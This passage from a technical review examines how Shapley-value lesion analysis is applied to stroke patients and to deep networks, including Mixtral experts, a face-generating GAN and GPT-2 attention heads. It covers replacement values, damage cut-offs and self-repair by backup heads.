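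Error bars would settle the matter, but Dixit and colleagues give none. They could have calculated them without running the model again, because the analysis already produces a marginal contribution for every expert in every ordering, and the spread of these gives the standard error. Another check is whether using more orderings changes the results. In the whole-brain study of the same year, Fakhar and colleagues compared results from 1,000 and 10,000 orderings and found a correlation of 1. That finding does not carry over to Mixtral, because the simulated brain regions produced smooth signals, whereas Mixtral was scored on a small number of right and wrong answers.

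The claim that Mixtral contains language-specific experts needs the same caution. With 256 experts and nine tasks, about 115 of the 2,304 contributions would differ from their true values by more than two standard errors by chance, so some experts would look specialised for a language when they are not. Removing the supposed specialists is a better test. *Beyond Feature Attribution* reports that removing certain units made it harder for the model to produce a language but left its comprehension of that language intact. This resembles the dissociations that neurologists look for and would be one of the project's most interesting results if it held up, but the 2025 paper does not repeat it.

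Engineers who want to compress Mixtral can also remove a quarter of its experts with methods that need far less computation than this ranking. In *Not All Experts are Equal* (2024), choosing two of the eight experts in each layer to discard took about 30 minutes. The smaller model's average score on a set of general tasks fell by about 2.9 points, from 67.6. That loss isn't directly comparable with the 14 points lost on GSM8K, because removing experts lowers scores more in mathematics than in most tasks.

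*MoE Pathfinder* (Yang, Tian and Song, 2025) presents a method that scores whole routes through the layers. The instruction-tuned version of Mixtral's accuracy on GSM8K was 54.6% after the method removed a quarter of the experts and 30.1% after it removed half.

A ranking also has to outperform random selection. Janati and colleagues ranked experts by how much a brief round of training changed the router's weights for them. On a difficult test of general knowledge where the intact Mixtral scored 44.8%, removing one expert per layer by this ranking reduced the score to 40.2%, while removing one at random reduced it to 41.9%. With four experts removed per layer, the score was 27.5% using the ranking and 16.3% using random selection. A method can thus be better than random selection for heavy pruning but worse for light pruning, so any claim about removing 70 experts should be checked against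 the removal of 70 random ones.

The result for Mixtral is also weak evidence of how redundant mixture-of-experts models are in general. *EAC-MoE* (2025) compares several such models and finds that Mixtral spreads its tokens more evenly over its experts than the others and begins to lose accuracy sooner when experts are skipped. Two of the other models kept most of their accuracy until the share of skipped experts approached 40%.

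Newer models are also much harder to analyse in this way because they have many more experts. Qwen3.5-122B, the largest that Tseng and colleagues examined, has 256 experts in each of 48 layers, or 12,288 in total. A thousand orderings would produce about 12 million coalitions, which at three seconds each would take one processor more than 14 months. For the same score, the average contribution of an expert would be 48 times smaller than in Mixtral. An investigator would have to group the experts, for instance by layer, or analyse only part of the model.

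### An image generator taken apart

The third network was a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two parts in competition, one to generate images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. After training, the generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, here a face. Dixit and colleagues treated its 1,987 filters as elements. A filter detects or produces a small pattern across the whole image.

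Shapley modes map which pixels each filter affects and by how much. Filters with similar maps probably work on the same feature. Dixit and colleagues grouped such filters into clusters and could erase a face's hair, teeth or eyes by removing whole clusters.

The maps also revealed an "inverted hierarchy" in the generator. In a network that classifies images, early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers respond to whole objects. The generator works in the reverse order. This is to be expected, since a generator has to end with pixels, whereas a classifier starts with them. The result is therefore useful mainly as a check that the modes pick out something real.

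The removals are the strongest evidence in this experiment because, as in the digit classifier, they test a prediction by intervening in the network. Removing those filters produced a face without teeth, which shows that they are needed for the teeth. Showing that they serve only the teeth would also require measuring how much the rest of the face changes, over many faces, and comparing this with the change caused by removing the same number of randomly chosen filters.

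The maps are harder to interpret than they look because they record positions rather than features. In portraits that are all cropped the same way, hair usually covers the same pixels, so a filter that darkens the background near the top of the picture could get a map much like that of a filter that produces hair. Such maps would work less well for a generator of street scenes, where a car may be anywhere.

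The other difficulty is that the method averages over random orderings of the filters. In about half of them, a filter's marginal contribution is measured when most of the other filters are missing and the picture may not resemble a face. What a filter adds to a meaningless blur therefore counts as much towards its mode as what it adds to a nearly complete portrait. Someone who wants to edit faces cares mainly about the second, and could learn it by measuring contributions only when few filters are missing. The results would then no longer be true Shapley values, and the maps would no longer add up to the image.

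Mixtral raises the same problem. If performance collapses once tens of important experts are gone, most coalitions in each ordering score close to zero, and restoring one more expert makes no difference. Most of the credit then goes to experts that join late in an ordering, when the model starts to work again. This wastes much of the computing time and makes an expert's value depend largely on a fairly narrow range of damage.

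### Shapley scores without lesions

Lesioning takes a lot of computation, so other researchers have looked for substitutes. Several proposals from 2026 still use the terminology of the Shapley value but don't involve lesions.

*SHAPE* (2026) uses the router's behaviour to choose which experts to remove. The experts that the router selects together for a token form a coalition, and the coalition's value is how often the router selects it. Each expert gets an equal share of the value of its coalitions, corrected for how often the router selects the others together without it. The method requires no runs of a lesioned model, and the paper states that it does not recover exact Shapley values.

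Routing frequencies show which experts are used together, whereas a marginal contribution measures the effect of removing one of them. In Mixtral, the router always selects two experts per layer, so coalitions of other sizes never occur. As with strokes, the investigator has only the patterns that happen to occur, but here none of them is a lesion, and a frequently chosen expert may still be easy to replace.

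*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) applies a similar idea to attention heads, the units in a language model that determine which tokens draw on which. A head's score is the entropy of its attention, or how unpredictably its focus moves from token to token, plus half the dividend of each pair that includes the head. Kaufman and colleagues had used the same pair dividend for yeast genes. The score ignores the dividends of larger groups. If two heads each have an entropy of 3 bits, and the value of the pair is their joint entropy of 5 bits, the dividend is 5 − 3 − 3 = −1 because the heads overlap by one bit. Each head then scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

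Such a score measures how much varied and distinctive activity a head has, but not whether the rest of the network uses that activity. Experiments on the echo state networks had already shown that a nearly silent unit can contribute a great deal.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) stays closer to the original aim. Its elements are paths, the separate routes by which a signal can travel through a network. An investigator can test a path by replacing its signal, but the effect depends on what the other paths carry. With k paths, each path has 2^(k−1) such contexts. One unit in the experiments had 16,384 paths, so calculating exact Shapley values was infeasible.

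The proposed measure, Path Contribution, takes much less computation than the Shapley value and shares its efficiency property, so the contributions of all the paths add up to the output. It equals the Shapley value exactly when the output is multilinear in the signals on the paths, meaning that the output changes linearly with each signal when the others are held fixed. A product of two signals meets this condition, but a function that levels off, such as tanh, does not, and the two measures can then disagree. An investigator could compare them on a group of paths small enough to compute exact Shapley values before relying on Path Contribution for the rest.

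## What carries over between brains and deep networks

MSA involves the same calculation whether the elements are brain regions or experts in a language model, but the scores come from very different experiments:

| | Stroke patients | Deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the lesions | Nobody; the arteries determine them | The investigator |
| What a lesion is | Dead tissue, often only part of a region | A substitute output, such as zero or an average |
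| Adaptation afterwards | Weeks or months of recovery | None, unless the investigator retrains the network |
| What is scored | A clinical test, usually taken once | Any output, on as many inputs as computing time allows |
| Coalitions observed | 37 of 256 for the left hemisphere in one study | At most 256,000 of about 10^77 for Mixtral |

How the coalitions were selected matters more than the share tested, which is larger for the stroke patients (last row). Random orderings give an unbiased estimate however small the share. They also separate elements that strokes would damage together. On average, a third of the coalitions in a random ordering contain exactly one of any two given elements, whereas none of the 40 patients in the example had damage to just one of A and B. An investigator who can choose the lesions therefore avoids the problems of correlated damage and missing patterns.

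Other problems remain. Redundant elements still share credit, and a single value per element cannot show how. Calculating the values also takes a lot of computation. Ghorbani and Zou ran an image classifier, Inception-v3, about 45 million times to rank its 17,216 filters, which took 21 hours on 100 machines. The values also still depend on the performance score. When Ghorbani and Zou replaced accuracy with a measure of how easily an attacker could fool the same classifier, the two sets of values had a rank correlation of only 0.3.

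The choice of elements may be even more open in deep networks than in the brain, where an atlas at least starts from anatomy. An investigator can lesion layers, attention heads, single neurons, or mathematical combinations of neurons. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect, which an analysis of whole layers could not have shown.

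### What to put in place of a unit

A dead brain region sends no signals, whereas a lesioned artificial unit still passes a number to later units, and the investigator has to choose that number. Dixit and colleagues used zero for the neurons of their digit classifier and the filters of their image generator. But a unit may never output zero in normal use, in which case the lesion adds an unusual signal as well as removing the usual one.

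Ahmad and colleagues put all such replacements on one scale. They pair each statement with a near-identical one that has the opposite answer and calculate

dose = 2(m − v)/Δ

where v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the unit's activity on the two statements, and Δ is its activity on the partner statement minus its activity on the original. A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes its information about the answer, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite answer.

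Suppose a unit's activity is 6 for a true statement and 4 for its false partner, so each value lies 1 from the midpoint of 5. Zero lies 5 below that midpoint. Setting the unit to zero is therefore a dose of −5 for the true statement, five times as strong as swapping the two values. For the false statement the dose is +5, which exaggerates the correct signal. Zeroing the unit pushes the model towards "false" for both statements, although the investigator only meant to remove information.

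Ghorbani and Zou instead fixed each filter at its mean output to preserve the layer's average signal. In the example, the mean would be near 5 and the dose near 0. But the mean can also be unusual for a particular input. If the overall mean is 5.5 and the unit's activity is 5.1 for one true statement and 4.9 for its partner, the dose is again 5.

A third option is to resample, replacing the unit's output with its output for some other input. Saggie-Wexler and colleagues did something similar in 2006 when they made neurons fire at random at their usual rate. The replacement value is realistic by itself, but it may not be consistent with the other units' outputs.

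Resampling removes only the information that differs between the two inputs. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, using GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. Some heads detect which name is repeated. If the other input swaps the two names, it also contains a repeated name, and several of these heads seem unimportant. If the other input has three different names, it contains no repetition, and the same heads rank among the most important.

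Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, show how much Shapley values can depend on what replaces an absent element, though they studied the inputs of networks and not their internal units. One of their examples is equivalent to a score of 100 × (x − 2) × (y − 3), with x = 3 and y = 4. If absent inputs are set to x = 2 and y = 3, each input has a Shapley value of 50. If they are set to x = 1 and y = 1, x has a Shapley value of −100 and y has a value of 0.

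They also measured the effects that each replacement left behind or created, relative to the input's original effects. The mean did better than zero on handwritten digits (0.30 against 1.17) but worse on small photographs (0.80 against 0.66). Values they trained for the purpose did best on both (0.22 and 0.12). No simple replacement is safe by default, so an investigator should check whether a ranking holds when using the mean or resampled values instead of zero.

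### How much damage should count

In a random ordering, an element is equally likely to be in any position, so when it joins, any number of the other elements, from none to all, is equally likely to be intact. About half of its marginal contributions therefore come from a system with more than half of its elements missing. In a stroke study with 26 regions, only 5 of the 26 positions (19%) involve five or fewer lesioned regions.

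Large networks often stop working long before half of their elements are gone. Inception-v3 fails once a random 10% of its filters are missing, so roughly nine in ten of a filter's marginal contributions are close to zero. Ghorbani and Zou skip these by removing filters one at a time and stopping when accuracy drops below a threshold. This makes the calculation about ten times faster and should change the Shapley values little.

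Deep damage is more troublesome when the network still gets a meaningful score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured GPT-2's preference for the correct name as a margin, the difference between its raw scores for the two names. They then lesioned a known circuit of 26 heads, the other 118 heads, or both:

| Heads left intact | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| All 144 | 0 |
| Only the circuit | 1.44 |
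| Only the other 118 | 4.75 |
| None | 3.68 |

Removing every head does less harm than removing the circuit alone. The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the margin when the circuit is intact but subtract about 1.07 when it is missing. If we treat the circuit and these 118 heads as two elements, the Shapley value of the 118 heads is the average of their two effects, about 0.19. This is far below the 1.44 they contribute in the working model.

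One remedy is to ignore heavily damaged networks. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) stop measuring when fewer than half of the attention heads remain, to favour the effects that heads have in a mostly intact model. This changes more than the computing time. Imagine a large network whose performance is 100 or 0, and count only the marginal contributions made when at least half of the network is intact, with all others set to zero. The total credit for the elements that matter would then be:

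| Elements that matter | Full Shapley values | With the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| One indispensable element | 100 | 50 |
| Two, either of which is enough | 100 | 25 |
| Two, both of which are needed | 100 | 75 |
| Six, any of which is enough | 100 | 1.6 |
| Six, all of which are needed | 100 | 98.4 |

The total credit distributed is v(all) minus the average score at the cut-off. With six interchangeable elements, a random half of the network lacks all six only one time in 64, so it scores 98.4 on average and only 1.6 of the full 100 is left to distribute. The cut-off moves credit away from redundant elements, the ones that multiple lesions were meant to reveal.

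A cut-off based on the number of elements preserves symmetry, additivity and the null player condition but not efficiency, because the values no longer sum to v(all) − v(none). The truncated formula for stroke patients restores the total but violates the null player condition by giving useless regions a positive value. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, so any truncation that changes the values must violate at least one. Stopping at a performance threshold can also violate additivity, because the stopping point depends on the score.

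Whether a cut-off helps depends on the question. An engineer who plans to remove a tenth of a model's experts should care mostly about light damage. Someone looking for backups needs heavier damage, and would do better to report the average contribution separately for light, moderate and heavy damage than to combine the levels or discard any. Estimated MSA already produces the numbers needed to do this.

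### Recovery after a stroke and compensation in a network

Stroke patients can recover after the lesion, so the score of a coalition depends on when researchers measure it. Two studies of the same patients, one in the first week and one after six months, could give different Shapley values and both be correct. Recovery may be why the motor cortex was missing from the 2025 results of Toba and colleagues.

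A network with fixed weights gives the same score every time, but it can compensate for damage too. In this process, called self-repair, later components make up for the loss of earlier ones while the network is processing the same input. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a clear case in GPT-2 small. Three "name mover" heads help write the correct name, but removing them lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads compensate by increasing their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

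It is tempting to think that the backups detect the damage and switch on, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches. In their account, a later unit's contribution follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is the part of the later unit's contribution that does not depend on the lesioned unit, and γ is a fixed number. If own is 1 and γ is −2, the later unit contributes −1 in the intact network, 1 when the earlier unit carries no information, and 3 when the earlier unit's signal is reversed. Someone who compares only the intact and lesioned networks would see the later unit change from hindering to helping, although the same formula gives its contribution in every case.

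Lines fitted to the results at three doses predicted the results at two doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Of the 81 later units examined, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the earlier unit. These results are good evidence against a sudden switch, though other smooth curves might fit as well, and the results come mainly from one task, with the answer read at a single word. The backup heads in GPT-2 fit the account in one respect, since they were already contributing 0.57 before any lesion.

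Not every head labelled "backup" compensates for lesions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three such heads had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were lesioned. They used resampled outputs, whereas Gong and colleagues set outputs to zero, which may explain part of the difference. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports that networks for tabular data often recover in later layers after one layer is skipped, but that one of them, TabPFN 2.5, typically does not recover from damage to its early layers.

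In MSA, self-repair is a form of redundancy, and the scores from multiple lesions already include it. Recovery after a stroke is different because it changes the value function. The closest equivalent in a network is retraining after each lesion, as Fakhar and colleagues did with the readout of their echo state network. An investigator could compare Shapley values with and without retraining to separate the capacity the system already had from the capacity it can acquire.

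### Multiple lesions in interpretability research

Shapley values for the parts of deep networks have two separate origins. Ghorbani and Zou developed *Neuron Shapley* from work on crediting the inputs and training examples of machine-learning models, and they cite none of the lesion studies. They nevertheless arrived at the same basic procedure as estimated MSA. Their main addition was adaptive sampling, so that most of the computing time goes to filters that are not yet clearly in or out of the top group.

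Shapley values can also help repair a model. A classifier that inferred gender from photographs was right for only 54.7% of Black women. Removing the filters with the most negative values for accuracy on a balanced set of faces raised this to 81.9% without any retraining.

Held and Yang adapted this method to the 144 attention heads of a multilingual model. For each of 15 languages, they removed the four to nine heads with negative values for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy rose in every language, significantly in 12, and in Chinese it rose from 73.5% to 77.2%. One head helped with Swahili but hindered the other 14 languages. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, used the same procedure, including the cut-off at half the heads, for 67 grammatical constructions in the models BERT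 and RoBERTa. Related constructions tended to depend on the same heads, and removing just the top ten heads for a construction greatly reduced accuracy.

Such studies are still unusual. Researchers who trace circuits in language models mostly change one component at a time. The original study of the name-completion circuit found the backup heads by lesioning groups of heads together, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues say that this kind of search does not scale and is no longer standard practice.

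Their measurements show that a single lesion can understate a head's contribution. Lesioning one name mover head in the otherwise intact model lowers the margin by only 0.29, but restoring the same head in a model that is processing the altered sentence raises the margin by 2.58, more than any other head does. These two tests roughly correspond to the head joining last and joining first in an ordering. The Shapley value also includes the head's contributions at the positions in between.

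Gong and colleagues offer a compromise that needs fewer evaluations. They remove a known group of heads and rank the others by how much more each one matters after the removal. For GPT-2 small this takes 284 evaluations, compared with about 144,000 for a thousand random orderings. A documented backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But the investigator has to know which group to remove. When the heads removed were other trios whose loss did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, below the 50% expected by chance.

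### From contribution to mechanism

A Shapley value measures how much an element contributes, but not how. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for the experts in Mixtral, and Fakhar and Hilgetag describe the values as a first step that shows which elements merit closer study.

An element can have a high Shapley value for reasons that have little to do with the task as people understand it. Ghorbani and Zou found that one of the most important filters for recognising dumbbells responded to the shape of a dumbbell, and another responded to people with visible arms. Photographs of dumbbells often include arms, so both filters improve accuracy, and researchers can tell them apart only by inspecting the images that activate them.

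Interactions narrow down the possible arrangements of a network's parts but do not identify a single one. In GPT-2, the heads that detect repeated names and the heads that push the output toward the wrong name both have positive interactions with the rest of the model as a whole. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found, however, that the two types of head have interactions of opposite sign with one particular group of heads. A positive overall interaction can therefore come from different arrangements.

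Investigators can also read a network's exact weights, which they cannot do in a patient. Ahmad and colleagues compared the output weights of the important neurons with the input weights of each later unit. The better the two matched, the more strongly the later unit depended on the earlier unit, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the 81 units. The match predicted how strong the dependence was, but not whether the later unit would reinforce or oppose the signal.

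This access makes networks useful as test beds for neuroscience. An investigator could estimate a trained network's Shapley values from freely chosen lesions, then discard most of the scores and keep only those from lesions in which certain units fail together, as brain regions do in a stroke. Running predicted MSA on the remaining scores would show how well it recovers the original estimates. This would test the method on a function that nobody had simplified in advance, unlike the simulations with stroke patients, which used functions that depended on one, two or three regions.

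The choice of test network matters, however. Researchers often test their methods on small transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from hand-written code. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these and found practically no interaction between a component and the rest of the network in 99. A method based on single lesions could do well on such networks and still fail on a trained one.

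A trained network can show only that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect. For example, the network that Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved produced a Sprague effect without plasticity, but plasticity may still contribute to the effect in cats.
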